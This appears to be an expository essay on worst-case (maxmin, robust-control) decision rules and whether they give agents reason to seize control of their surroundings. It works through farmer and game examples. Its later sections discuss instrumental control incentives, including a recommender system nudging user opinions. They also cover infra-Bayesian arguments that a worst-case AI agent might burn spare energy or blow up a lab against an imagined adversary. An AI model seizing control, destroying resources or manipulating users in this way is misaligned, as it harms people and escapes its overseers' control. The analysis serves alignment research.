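# Does planning for the worst case reward control over the environment?

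## What it means to plan for the worst case

Planning for the worst case is a rule for choosing when the chances are unknown. For each action, an agent works out the lowest average payoff under any account of the world the agent takes seriously. It then picks the action for which this lowest average is highest.

A farmer must plant before she knows the weather. Maize earns her 100 in a wet year and 20 in a dry one, while sorghum earns 50 either way. Her records are thin, and she is confident only that the chance of a wet year is between 30 and 70 per cent. If she is an expected-utility agent, she settles on one probability, say 50 per cent, and plants maize because it averages 60. A worst-case agent would instead consider the whole range and choose the crop with the higher minimum average. Maize averages between 44 and 76 across the range and sorghum always earns 50, so she would plant sorghum.

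Instead of planting sorghum, she could drill a well and control how much water the maize gets. If the field depends on a stream, she could buy the upstream neighbour's sluice gate and weld it shut. Each of these options might improve her worst case, but they would affect her neighbours very differently. Does guarding against an imagined opponent give an agent reason to take control of its surroundings, or reason to depend on them less? On one view, an agent that treats everything outside its control as hostile will want to control a great deal, and will take away others' options as fearful states sometimes do. The opposing view is that such an agent mainly looks for actions whose results do not depend on what it cannot predict.

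### From games against nature to robust control

The idea of an opponent came from game theory. John von Neumann had studied games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and in which a careful player picks the move with the best guaranteed result. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald applied this to decisions under uncertainty. According to *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, he did so by treating uncertainty, or "Nature", as the second player. Nature here is only a way of describing the minimum in a formula.

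An agent that obeys Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms acts as though it held one definite probability for every event. Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961 that this seems to leave no room for uncertainty as something distinct from risk, where outcomes are unknown but their probabilities are known. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, a textbook chapter by the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, divides this uncertainty into two kinds. An agent may not know how to weight several models against one another, or it may suspect that each model is wrong in ways it cannot name. Hansen and Sargent call only the first kind ambiguity. In the wider sense, ambiguity covers both kinds and means any uncertainty to which the agent cannot attach a single probability. It is also called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who separated it from risk in 1921.

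In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler weakened the axioms and derived an agent that has a set of probability models and judges each action by the worst of them, a rule called maxmin expected utility. Meanwhile, engineers working on robust control had been designing rules for controlling machines that still work when the model of the machine is inaccurate, and Hansen and Sargent brought that work into economics. Their *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* (2004) describes the agent common to both traditions as one that refuses to reduce its models to one by assigning probabilities to them. It behaves as though "a perverse nature" chose the worst model after seeing the agent's rule.

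### The two formulas

Maxmin expected utility is short to write down:

$$\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in P}\ E_p[u(a)]$$

Here $a$ is an action and $u(a)$ is its payoff, which varies with how things turn out. The model set $P$ contains the probability models that the agent takes seriously and does not weight against one another. $E_p$ is the average payoff under one of those models, $p$. The formula takes the minimum over models first, then the maximum over actions. For the farmer, $P$ covers every chance of a wet year from 0.3 to 0.7. The inner minimum is 44 for maize and 50 for sorghum, so the outer maximum is 50, from sorghum.

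Gilboa and Schmeidler treat $P$ as part of the agent's preferences. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) builds it around a single model $q$, which the agent regards as a decent approximation. $P$ then contains every model whose relative entropy from $q$ is below a fixed number. Relative entropy measures how far a model is from $q$. It is the average, under that model, of the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for an outcome to $q$'s, and it is zero when the two agree. The farmer's range is such a set, where $q$ is an even chance and the limit is about 0.08.

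Multiplier preferences replace the fixed boundary with a price:

$$\max_{a}\ \min_{p}\ \left\{E_p[u(a)] + \theta\, R(p,q)\right\}$$

$R(p,q)$ is the relative entropy of $p$ from the main model $q$, and $\theta$ is the penalty parameter. Nature can now choose almost any model to minimize the total in the braces, but moving further from $q$ adds a penalty to that total. A low $\theta$ keeps the penalty small, which makes nature a strong opponent. According to *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, one of QuantEcon's open lectures on quantitative economics, nature's best reply is to multiply the probability of each outcome by $\exp(-u/\theta)$ and rescale the probabilities to sum to one. This shifts probability from good outcomes to bad ones. The example below uses an even chance of rain as the farmer's main model.

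| Penalty parameter $\theta$ | Chance of a wet year that nature picks against maize | Score of maize | Score of sorghum | She plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 50% | 60 | 50 | Maize |
| 100 | 31% | 52 | 50 | Maize |
| 50 | 17% | 45 | 50 | Sorghum |
| Close to 0 | Close to 0% | 20 | 50 | Sorghum |

If the penalty rate for changing the odds is infinite, the farmer maximizes expected utility. If it is near zero, she considers only each crop's worst year. The sorghum column is the same at every rate because sorghum earns the same in any weather. Changing the odds can't lower its value, so nature stays at the main model and incurs no penalty.

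The two formulas are closely related, since a penalty on nature can stand in for a limit and vice versa, but they can still favour different choices. With a penalty parameter of about 94, nature chooses exactly the 30 per cent that the farmer's original range allowed. Maize scores 44 and loses when the limit is used, but the penalty formula adds nature's penalty to the score, so maize gets 52 and wins. Findings about an agent that uses one formula therefore need not apply unchanged to an agent that uses the other.

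### What the opponent is for

For each action, the agent works out the lowest average payoff it could get, whichever model is right, and then chooses the action for which that minimum is highest. This is a two-person zero-sum game in which the agent chooses an action to raise the payoff and an imagined opponent, called nature, chooses a model to lower it. Economists already know how to solve such games. Robust control mostly uses models with linear dynamics and squared losses, in which nature's problem has the same form as the agent's. QuantEcon's *Robustness* therefore solves both problems with one standard method, and the solution is a pair of rules, each the best reply to the other.

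Under fairly general conditions, the result is the same whether the agent or nature moves first. If nature moves first, the agent faces one known model and an ordinary expected-utility problem. The worst-case action is therefore also the best action for someone who believes nature's model. For example, an expected-utility agent who was sure that three years in ten are wet would also plant sorghum.

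Unlike a convinced pessimist, who brings the same belief to every decision, a worst-case planner assumes whichever model is worst for the action being evaluated. For a crop that rots in the wet, that would be a 70 per cent chance of rain. Hansen and Sargent therefore warn against reading worst-case probabilities as the agent's beliefs, and call them "a device to implement robustness".

People who use the method are fairly insistent that the imagined opponent is an analytical tool. QuantEcon cautions against seeing the decision-maker as paranoid, because the aim is a rule that works well across a set of models. Hansen and colleagues use a malevolent second player to make the decision-maker explore how fragile each candidate rule is. QuantEcon's *Robust Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, which covers several such agents at once, places the opponent in each agent's own mind, where it helps the agent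 compute bounds.

This seems a good answer to the charge of paranoia, but it only addresses the agent's motive. The formula selects the same action whether the agent believes nature is hostile or only calculates as if it were. If welding the gate shut carries the best guarantee, a worst-case farmer welds it shut, even if she bears her neighbour no ill will. The effect on the neighbour depends on which actions carry the best guarantees. That question is also central to a dispute among AI researchers over an imagined opponent they call Murphy.

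### What holds nature back

If every model were admissible, each action would lead to the worst possible outcome in at least one of them. Pests could take the maize, hail could flatten the sorghum, and the well could run dry. All actions would then have the same minimum, and the farmer would have no more reason to plant her seed than to burn it. The last row of the table avoids this only because the example fixes what each crop earns in each kind of weather, so that only the weather can vary.

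A price that is too low can have the same effect. Consider a single step of a robust control problem in which the agent wants some quantity, such as inflation measured from its target, to end up near zero. Let $y$ be where the agent's action would leave it if the main model were right, and let $w$ be nature's push. Nature then maximises

$$k\,(y + c\,w)^2 - \theta\, w^2,$$

where $k$ is the agent's loss per squared unit of error and $c$ is how far a push of one unit moves the quantity. If $\theta$ is larger than $kc^2$, the price of a push eventually outruns the damage, and nature stops at $w = kcy/(\theta - kc^2)$. If $\theta$ is smaller than $kc^2$, the damage outruns the price for ever. The loss then has no ceiling whatever $y$ is, and all the agent's actions are equally and infinitely bad.

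So every usable version of the rule limits what nature can do, and the interesting question is how tightly. Kasa, an economist who writes about robust decision rules, explicitly bounds his "evil agent" to keep people in the model from being too pessimistic. Hansen and colleagues allow only models that are hard to distinguish from the main one with a finite amount of data. In their continuous-time setting, this means nature can shift the average direction of the shocks but not their volatility.

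Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, propose using detection error probabilities to judge how much robustness is plausible. A detection error probability is the chance that a statistical test, using the available records, picks the wrong one of two models. Suppose the farmer tests an even chance of rain against a 30 per cent chance by choosing whichever fits her records better. With twenty seasons of records, she picks the wrong model about 18 per cent of the time, so she can reasonably keep worrying about the drier one. With a hundred seasons, she errs about 2 per cent of the time. If the even chance still fits those records better, the drier model hardly belongs in the set of models she plans for.

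The yardstick works best where events repeat. A rival's intentions and unprecedented situations leave only a short record, which rules out few possibilities, so worst-case reasoning is probably least restrained in those cases. Restraint matters because a guarantee requires giving something up. Hansen and Sargent note that exclusive attention to bad outcomes can produce extreme policies that do poorly in more normal conditions. If the even chance was right all along, the farmer who plants sorghum gives up an average of ten units a year.

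### Control, removing options and reducing exposure

Control means deciding an uncertain outcome oneself instead of leaving it to nature or another agent. The farmer who drills a well takes control of the water supply. Removing options, as with the welded gate, is the form of control that takes away actions another agent could have chosen. Reducing exposure means choosing actions whose payoff depends less on the uncertain outcome, without changing who or what decides it. The farmer who plants sorghum still has no control over the rain, but the harvest depends less on it.

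Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, a journal article with the same title as their chapter, draw a similar line in formal terms. A decision can change the probabilities of what happens, or it can change how far the agent's reward depends on what happens. An investor who picks a portfolio does only the latter, because the choice leaves the returns on the individual assets as they were. In a control problem the decision also enters the outcome itself:

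$$w = A + B\delta + C\epsilon$$

Here $w$ is what happens next, $\delta$ is the decision, $\epsilon$ is a random shock, $A$ is what would happen without either, and $B$ and $C$ are the strengths of the decision and the shock. In the portfolio case, the decision has no influence on $w$. An agent that does influence $w$ controls it only to the extent that its decision can outweigh or cancel the shock.

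In the maxmin formula, control narrows the range of models over which an action's minimum payoff is taken, while reducing exposure makes the payoff more nearly equal across that range. Either can raise the minimum. The formula does not favour one over the other, so whether worst-case planning rewards control depends on which actions are available and what must be given up to take them.

Some standard examples cannot show whether planning for the worst case rewards control, because they give the agent no way to influence its environment. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* models a household that distrusts its forecast of its own income. This distrust gives it a precautionary motive to save, which reduces its exposure, but it cannot influence the income. It also saves exactly as much as a trusting household that is somewhat more patient, so only asset prices distinguish the two.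 Hansen and Sargent have an agent guess from data which of two models produced them. As the penalty parameter falls towards zero, the agent moves its cut-off until it does equally well under either model. This removes its exposure to which model is true, but the problem gave it no other way to protect itself.

The case for control relies on an analogy with states. In a security dilemma, the steps one party takes for its own safety make others less safe. The others may then take steps of their own, and in the political scientist Robert Jervis's account, this can happen even when nobody wants a conflict. The analogy has a gap, because the farmer's welded gate cannot make natural conditions worse than the plan already assumes, but it can provoke the neighbour. A worst-case agent that leaves the neighbour's response out of its set of models will overestimate the gate's value.

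## What a worst-case agent would pay for control and for reducing exposure

The case for control begins with a simple fact about guarantees. Let $A$ be the set of actions open to the agent, $B$ the set of moves open to nature or to a rival, and $u(a,b)$ the agent's payoff when action $a$ meets move $b$. The most that the agent can guarantee itself is

$$v(A,B)=\max_{a\in A}\ \min_{b\in B}\ u(a,b)$$

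An extra action in $A$ can't lower $v$, because the old actions keep the same minimums and the agent can ignore the new one. Removing a move from $B$ can't lower $v$ either, because each action's minimum then covers fewer cases. So an agent that ranks situations by $v$ never does worse by gaining options or removing someone else's.

Game theorists call this number the player's security level. They usually let the player randomize, which doesn't affect the argument. In *Disarmament Games*, Deng and Conitzer (2017) study players who give up actions before a game starts. They use half of the result, that removing a player's actions can't raise that player's security level.

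Either change may also bring no gain. A new action helps only if its minimum is above $v$. Removing a move helps only if some action would then do better than $v$ against every remaining move. If the farmer's neighbour has two sluice gates and either one can dry out her field, welding one shut does not improve her worst case.

An expected-utility agent doesn't lose from an extra action either, provided nobody else reacts to it. The two agents differ over $B$. Some of the moves that other people might make are helpful, and an expected-utility agent lowers its own average by removing them. A worst-case agent loses nothing by removing them, because its minimum never depended on them. Much of the case for control depends on the worst-case agent placing no value on good that others might do but might not.

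### A partner who might do harm

Suppose an agent works with a partner who may help it (worth 10), do nothing (0) or harm it (−10). The numbers here and below are illustrative and show only the direction of each effect. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an expected-utility agent values the partner at 6 + 0 − 1 = 5. A worst-case agent that can't rule out any of the three outcomes values him at −10. The expected-utility agent would give up as much as 5 to keep the partner, while the worst-case agent would give up as much as 10 to be rid of him.

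The worst-case agent could remove the partner, for example by locking him out of the workshop. It could also walk away and work alone, which reduces its exposure and leaves him free to do as he likes. It ends up with 0 either way, so the rule alone gives it no reason to prefer one option over the other, although the partner would surely care which one it chose.

Something similar happens if the agent can block only the harm, so that the partner does nothing on the occasions when he would have done damage. An expected-utility agent values this arrangement at 6, but a worst-case agent values it at 0, the same as working alone. The worst-case agent could therefore throw the partner out if that cost even slightly less than blocking the harm. A designer could have the agent break ties by average payoff, but that helps only when the costs are exactly equal.

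The figure of −10 comes from a very wide model set, which includes a model where harm is certain. Suppose instead the agent is sure that the partner does nothing three times in ten, and doubts only how often he harms and how often he helps. If harm has chance $h$, the partner is worth

$$10(0.7-h)-10h = 7-20h,$$

which is positive as long as $h$ is below 0.35. A worst-case agent whose experience rules out anything above 0.3 would keep him. One that has just met him might not.

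### The price of each remedy

Now suppose that nature determines whether the agent gets 0 or 10, with an average of 5. The agent can buy either control, which lets it choose the 10, or a safe alternative that gives 6 whatever nature does.

| | Expected-utility agent | Worst-case agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying exposed | 5 | 0 |
| Value of control | 10 | 10 |
| Value of the safe alternative | 6 | 6 |
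| Most it would pay for control | 5 | 10 |
| Most it would pay for the safe alternative | 1 | 6 |

An agent that plans for the worst case would give up 5 more for either remedy than one that plans for the average, so the ranking of the two remedies stays the same. The increase is equal for any remedies that remove all doubt, because the two agents agree on how good the outcome is with such a remedy and disagree only about how bad it is to go without. On these assumptions, worst-case planning makes an agent value protection more, but it does not strengthen any preference for control over reducing exposure.

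Those prices also assume that the agent has nothing to fall back on except exposure. Often a safe alternative is already there for the taking, as sorghum was for the farmer. Write $m$ for the average payoff of staying exposed, $w$ for its worst payoff and $s$ for the payoff of the free alternative. Each agent will pay for control up to the difference between what control brings and the best it could do otherwise, so the worst-case agent's price exceeds the expected-utility agent's by

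$$\max(m,s)-\max(w,s).$$

| Payoff of the free safe alternative | Expected-utility agent's price for control | Worst-case agent's price for control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The extra demand for control shrinks as the fallback improves. It disappears once the fallback is as good as the average outcome of staying exposed, because neither agent would have stayed exposed anyway.

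If a well made every year as good as a wet one, the farmer's maize would always earn 100. As an expected-utility agent, she would pay up to 40 for the well, because maize already earns 60 on average. As a worst-case agent, she would pay up to 50, because sorghum already earns her 50. Without sorghum, she would pay up to 56, because maize guarantees her only 44. Having a hardy crop available therefore reduces the extra amount she would pay as a worst-case agent from 16 to 10.

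She could also buy a perfect forecast, then plant maize when it predicts rain and sorghum when it doesn't. This rule counts as an extra action in $A$ because she could not have followed it before. Gossner (2010), in *Ability and knowledge*, proved that giving a player in a game more information is exactly equivalent to giving the player more strategies. Over her range of chances, the rule's lowest average is 65, 15 more than sorghum alone. The expected-utility farmer would also pay 15, as her average would rise from 60 to 75. The worst-case farmer's doubts about the weather therefore raise what she would pay for the well but don't change what she would pay for the forecast.

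### What breaks the tie

Real remedies have different costs, can fail and can make people angry. Each of these factors can lead the two agents to choose differently, though not always in the same direction. In the cases below, an agent that stays exposed still gets a payoff of either 0 or 10, with an average of 5.

| Situation | Expected-utility agent | Worst-case agent |
|---|---|---|
| Control may fail, and each remedy costs 1 | Takes control (7.5 against 5) | Takes the safe alternative (5 against 4) |
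| Control is reliable but costs 6, and there is no safe alternative | Stays exposed (5 against 4) | Takes control (4 against 0) |
| Control costs 1 but may provoke retaliation, and there is no safe alternative | Takes control (6 against 5) | Stays exposed (0 against −6) |

In the first case, the attempt at control has a chance of success between 0.5 and 0.9, and the environment determines the payoff if it fails. The expected-utility agent uses the midpoint, 0.7, and treats failure as worth 5. It scores control at 7 + 1.5 − 1 = 7.5 and the safe alternative at 6 − 1 = 5. The worst-case agent uses a success chance of 0.5 and treats failure as worth 0, so it scores control at 5 + 0 − 1 = 4.

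The choice changes only when the agent is pessimistic about both the chance of success and the value of failure. Control would still be the better choice with a success chance of 0.7 and a failure worth 0, where it scores 6, or with a chance of 0.5 and a failure worth 5, where it scores 6.5. The expected-utility agent takes control whenever it puts the chance of success above 0.2, while the worst-case agent needs to be sure that the chance is above 0.6.

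This is probably the best reason to expect worst-case agents to prefer reducing exposure, since an attempt to take over something unfamiliar is rarely certain to succeed. But it holds only if the safe alternative really is safe. If that alternative might yield anything between 4 and 8, its guarantee after costs is 3, and the worst-case agent goes back to control because control has the higher guarantee.

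The second case best supports the opposite view. With no safe alternative, the worst-case agent will give up as much as 10 for control, while the expected-utility agent will give up only 5. If control requires an amount between the two, the worst-case agent takes over its surroundings and the expected-utility agent leaves them as they are, solely because their decision rules differ.

Retaliation is harder to account for, because the argument about $v$ compares situations in which nobody retaliates. An attempt at control adds to $A$, which can only help the agent. But if it angers someone into doing things they would not otherwise have considered, it also adds to $B$. That can only hurt the agent, so the net effect could be positive or negative.

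In the third case, control brings 10 unless the other party retaliates, which leaves the agent with −5. The expected-utility agent gives retaliation a chance of 0.2 and scores control at 8 − 1 − 1 = 6. The worst-case agent can't put a limit on that chance, so it scores control at −5 − 1 = −6 and prefers to stay exposed, even though its only other remedy is no longer available. If it could rule out any chance of retaliation of 0.6 or more, it would take control. It would also take control if its models left out retaliation, because it would then score control at 9. Two agents with the same decision rule could therefore behave in opposite ways if only one of them models other people's reactions.

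### The value of control and control incentives

Decision analysts call the price in these examples the value of control. In *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, Shachter and Heckerman (2010) define it as the most a decision-maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to control an uncertain variable in the best possible way. They compute it from influence diagrams, which are graphs of how decisions, uncertain variables and payoffs depend on one another.

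They distinguish this value, where the wizard chooses how the variable responds to other things, from the value of fixing the variable at its single best setting. For the farmer, this is the difference between a gate that she opens and closes as the rain requires and a gate welded in one position. The movable gate is worth at least as much, because she could always leave it in that position. In one of their examples, a shop gains nothing by fixing its sales forecast at "highest demand", because it can no longer learn anything about demand from the forecast, whereas a more accurate forecast would be worth paying for.

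Shachter and Heckerman assume that the decision-maker maximizes either the average payoff or an exponential utility of the payoff. The second assumption brings their measure closer to worst-case planning. Hansen and Sargent point out that a robust agent's choices also suit an agent who trusts its model completely but evaluates the future with an exponential formula. For a single decision under multiplier preferences, where nature is penalized for distorting the main model, the robust and exponential scores are identical. With a penalty parameter of 10, the gamble between 0 and 10 scores about 3.8, so the agent would pay about 6.2 for control, compared with 5 for an expected-utility agent and 10 for an agent facing an unrestrained nature.

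The wizard is also a convenient fiction because his magic has no side effects. Shachter and Heckerman stress how much depends on this assumption. They recall the story of a man who wishes for wealth on a monkey's paw and receives it through his son's death, and they give the example of a system upgrade that fixes old bugs but introduces new ones. In both, the intervention changes the payoff through something other than the variable it was meant to change. Retaliation can do the same, although neither example involves anyone who retaliates.

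Wanting to control something also differs from being able to. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, separate the two with causal influence diagrams, in which each arrow stands for a causal effect. A variable can have a positive value of control only if a chain of arrows leads from it to the payoff. For what they call an instrumental control incentive, the agent's own decision must also be able to change the payoff through that variable. Formally, some decision $d$ must satisfy

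$$E[U_{X_d}\mid o]\neq E[U\mid o]$$

under every optimal policy. Here $o$ is what the agent observes, $U$ is its payoff, and $U_{X_d}$ is the payoff if the variable $X$ took the value that $d$ would give it while everything else stayed as it was. A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to the payoff.

Rain therefore has a positive value of control for the farmer but gives her no control incentive, because she cannot affect it. She does have a control incentive for the water in her field if she can use a well or a gate. Planting sorghum also changes her harvest by making it depend less on rain, but her decision does not affect the harvest through the rain itself.

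*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains the restriction to variables that the agent can influence. An incentive should predict behaviour, but an agent can value control that it has no way of getting. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) also applies the idea to loss. Roughly, an agent that benefits from controlling a variable is worse off if it loses the ability to control it.

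Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The user's original opinions have a positive value of control, but the system can't change them. It can influence the opinions that the user forms after reading the posts, and a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. They suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts, so that changing the user's opinions no longer affects the reward.

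Everitt and colleagues prove their results for agents that make one decision and maximize expected utility, but their criterion for control incentives also holds for worst-case agents. If no chain runs from the decision through $X$ to the payoff, the decision cannot affect the payoff through $X$, whatever values the background variables take. Its average effect through $X$ is therefore zero under every model, including the worst. If there is such a chain, they show only that the incentive exists in some problem with that diagram. A worst-case agent with a single model has the same incentive in that problem, because it maximizes expected utility. Both kinds of agent therefore have the same list of things they might try to control.

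The difference is in how much the agent would give up, which the diagrams don't show. Everitt and colleagues note that their criteria can't compare the strength of different incentives, and that an analyst has to know the causal relationships before using them. A farmer who isn't sure how her neighbour would react to a welded gate, for example, isn't sure whether to draw one of the arrows.

### When extra options hurt

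Extra options never hurt an agent in a zero-sum game against a hostile environment, because the environment already chooses whatever is worst for the agent. Most dealings between people are not zero-sum. When interests partly agree, each party usually gets more than the minimum it can guarantee itself, and it can lose some of that surplus if the other party changes its behaviour in response to a new option.

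Deng and Conitzer give an example in which both players would gain by having fewer options. Each player can cooperate, defect or choose a painful action. The game is the same for both players, so the table gives only one player's payoffs for each combination of actions.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects | Other player takes the painful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0.1 |
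| Defect | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Take the painful action | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting is best for each player whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. Suppose one player, Ann, gives up the option to defect. The other, Bob, would still defect, and Ann would respond with the painful action, leaving both with 0.5. Bob then has a reason to give up defecting too, because once neither can defect, cooperating is best for both and each gets 3.

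A worst-case agent would refuse to join in giving up defection. At the start, each player can guarantee itself 0.5 by defecting. Once both have given up that option, the most a player can guarantee is 0.1, which it gets by cooperating if the opponent takes the painful action. Its guarantee falls by four fifths, even though the payoff it could expect from a sensible opponent triples.

The worst-case agent would also give up some of its payoff to remove a threat that the other player has no reason to carry out. Its guarantee at the start is 0.5 because the other player might choose the painful action. Removing that action would raise the guarantee to 1, so the agent would give up as much as 0.5 to remove it. But the other player always does better by defecting, so it would never have chosen the painful action. The agent misses this because it calculates its guarantee from the other player's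 possible actions without considering that player's interests.

Parties can also raise their guaranteed payoffs together, without either one taking control. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) looks for agreements that leave every player better off however the original game would have turned out. In one example, two countries dispute a seaway newly opened by melting ice, and each can announce its claim or send its navy. A country that announces gets 2 if the other also announces and 0 if the other sends its navy, so announcing guarantees it at least 0. If both send their navies, each gets −10.

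Under the proposed agreement, each country writes its choice on a piece of paper. The two papers determine which lottery over real claims the countries then carry out. A country that writes "announce" now gets an average of 2 even if the other writes "navy", so each country's guarantee rises from 0 to 2.

A worst-case agent would sign this agreement if it were sure that both sides would keep their word. Sauerberg and Oesterheld choose promises that an observer can check afterwards, so that courts or reputation could enforce them. Without such enforcement, a country that honours the agreement while the other breaks it could end up with −10, and a worst-case agent would have to take that outcome into account. Suitable agreements can also be hard to find. If the players can only promise not to take certain actions, deciding whether any such promise would leave everyone better off is NP-complete,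 so no known method does it quickly for every large game.

However, an agent can sometimes ignore other people's interests without being worse off. Suppose two farmers rely on one stream. Each can share the water, take extra, or break the dam, which hurts the breaker most. One farmer's payoffs, depending on what the neighbour does, are as follows.

| | Neighbour shares | Neighbour takes extra | Neighbour breaks the dam |
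|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Take extra | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Break the dam | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Two farmers who each respond sensibly to the other's interests both take extra and get 1.5 each. Two farmers who plan for the worst case both share and get 3 each. They share because taking extra would make each of them more dependent on the dam and guarantee only 0, while sharing guarantees 1. They cooperate out of fear of something no sensible neighbour would do. This cooperation is fragile, because a worst-case farmer whose neighbour takes extra gets only 1 while the neighbour gets 4.

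Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, show that such cases are not isolated exceptions. They compare players who follow maximin, the rule of choosing the best guaranteed payoff, with players who follow Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is a best reply to the other's. They point out that the guarantee is only a minimum, and a maximin player's actual payoff depends on what the other player does. If both players have at least two actions and one has at least three, there are games in which two maximin players both do better than in any Nash equilibrium, and small changes to the payoffs don't reverse the result.

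They also construct games that lack the shared stream's weakness, in which a maximin player never gets less than the Nash player it meets. In some of these games, a few maximin players could spread through a population of Nash players, and a population of maximin players would resist invasion by Nash players. The theorems don't show how often real disputes have such payoffs.

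## Whether an artificial worst-case agent would destroy resources or defer to people

An artificial agent that acts in the real world can't hold a complete model of it, because the world includes the agent's own machinery and may include more complicated agents. Theories of learning often avoid this problem by giving the agent a list of complete models and assuming that one is true. Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to do without that assumption.

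Filan (2021) interviewed Vanessa Kosoy about the theory for a podcast. He introduces her as a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and says she wrote the posts setting out the theory with Alex Appel. *Infra-Bayesianism*, an index of writing on the subject, dates the first post to August 2020.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, such as "every second digit of this sequence is a zero", may describe only part of the world. Its model set contains every model in which that statement holds, whatever the other digits are. Kosoy and Appel use the name Murphy for nature, which picks the worst model in the set. *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism* describes Murphy as "a malevolent deity" who wants the agent to suffer the greatest possible loss over its lifetime.

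The agent can hold several hypotheses at once and give each an ordinary probability, called its prior weight. Before any evidence comes in, its problem in simplified form is

$$\max_a\ \sum_i w_i \min_{p\in P_i} E_p[u(a)],$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of hypothesis $i$ and $P_i$ is its model set. The agent takes the minimum within each hypothesis and the average across them. If it has only one hypothesis, this is maxmin expected utility. If every hypothesis contains only one model, it is ordinary expected utility.

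### The argument for burning the fuel

In the comments under the first post, a reader asked what could constrain Murphy. Many rules wouldn't. For example, if the agent knows only that the world must be a legal chess position, Murphy can answer every move with checkmate, which is legal. A rule helps only if the agent's own actions can reduce Murphy's options. The reader first thought of limits on how much can change in one step, and then of limits on resources. If every change to the world uses up one of four tokens, the agent can leave Murphy fewer tokens by using them first. The reader concluded that an agent planning for the worst case would have some preference for destroying resources.

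One of the theory's developers replied that "Murphy" is only a name for the minimum, not an opponent that could use resources. The worry is then that an agent might spend resources to guard against bad outcomes, which is ordinary risk aversion. The developer agreed that very loose rules give the agent no basis for choosing, but thought this did little harm in practice, because a hypothesis under which the agent loses whatever it does can't affect its choice.

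The reader then proposed a more specific case, in which a hidden superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, wants the opposite of what the agent wants. If it could make every action equally bad, the agent could ignore it. But if it obeys the laws of physics, it needs energy to do damage. The agent could then limit the damage by burning the available energy, so its actions would no longer be equally bad.

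Calling Murphy a personification doesn't answer this, because a model in which spare energy feeds a disaster lowers the minimum whether or not anyone wills it. The developer's second reply was better because it put the case into an equation. In a hostile hypothesis, the possible harm grows with the energy available, while in an ordinary one the world behaves much as expected. Acting normally is worth 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Burning the energy is worth $x_0$ in the first and $x_1$ in the second. If $w$ is the weight on the ordinary hypothesis, the agent acts normally when

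$$w(1-x_1)\ \ge\ (1-w)\,x_0.$$

The left side is the weight on an ordinary world times the loss from burning in that world. The right side is the weight on a hostile world times the gain from burning in that world. The payoffs below are illustrative.

| | Hostile hypothesis | Ordinary hypothesis | Average, with weight 0.9 on the ordinary hypothesis | Minimum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn the energy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.3 |
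| Act normally | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

At a weight of 0.9, the agent prefers acting normally by a wide margin, and it would burn the energy only if the weight fell below about 0.42. But an agent that put both possibilities into a single model set would consider only the last column and burn the energy. So the reply works because of the prior, the part of infra-Bayesianism that resembles expected utility, and doesn't show that taking the minimum is harmless.

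A defender of the theory conceded much the same in another thread, using the example of a possible meteor strike. Under complete ambiguity about the meteor, a worst-case agent would spend much of its time saying tearful goodbyes. If the meteor belongs to a separate hypothesis with a small weight, the agent will take only actions that sacrifice very little in the ordinary case, such as phoning its parents.

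### How much the prior can do

Hopeless hypotheses also cancel out only because the agent has a prior over hypotheses. Suppose it gives weight 0.5 to a hypothesis in which every action earns 0, and halves the other two weights to 0.45 and 0.05. Acting normally now scores 0.45 and burning scores 0.16, half their previous scores, so the agent makes the same choice. If all the models were in a single set, the hopeless ones would leave the two actions tied at 0.

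An infra-Bayesian agent with a prior over hypotheses still takes the minimum within each one, so it can act differently from an expected-utility agent. Suppose that under the hostile hypothesis someone will use the spare energy, perhaps to ruin the agent (worth 0) and perhaps to help it (worth 1). An expected-utility agent that thinks these equally likely values acting normally at 0.5 under this hypothesis, the same as burning the energy. Since acting normally is better under the ordinary hypothesis, it never burns the energy if that hypothesis has any weight. The infra-Bayesian agent values acting normally at 0 under the hostile hypothesis because it ignores the possible help, as in the case of the partner who might do harm. It therefore burns the energy whenever the ordinary hypothesis has a weight below 0.42.

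Another reader pointed to hypotheses of intermediate breadth, under which the agent can still win, but only by using up resources against the imagined opponent. The reader's example was an agent that understands all of physics except one kind of particle. If a badly secured computer processed data from an experiment with that particle, the agent might treat the computer as hostile and blow up the laboratory. The answer was again that infra-Bayesian agents have a prior over hypotheses and don't start out in total ambiguity. That is a fair answer if the prior gives enough weight to hypotheses in which the particle is harmless, but the structure of the theory doesn't ensure that it does.

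The weight needed depends on the stakes. If acting normally under the hostile hypothesis leaves the agent with −10 instead of 0, then at a weight of 0.9 acting normally scores 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and burning scores higher, at 0.32. The reader suspected that the problem might be a case of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss determines a decision. Expected-utility agents have that problem too. Kosoy and Appel work with bounded payoffs, which they rescale to lie between 0 and 1. Rescaling makes the ordinary stakes look small beside the catastrophe, but it doesn't change the ranking of the actions.

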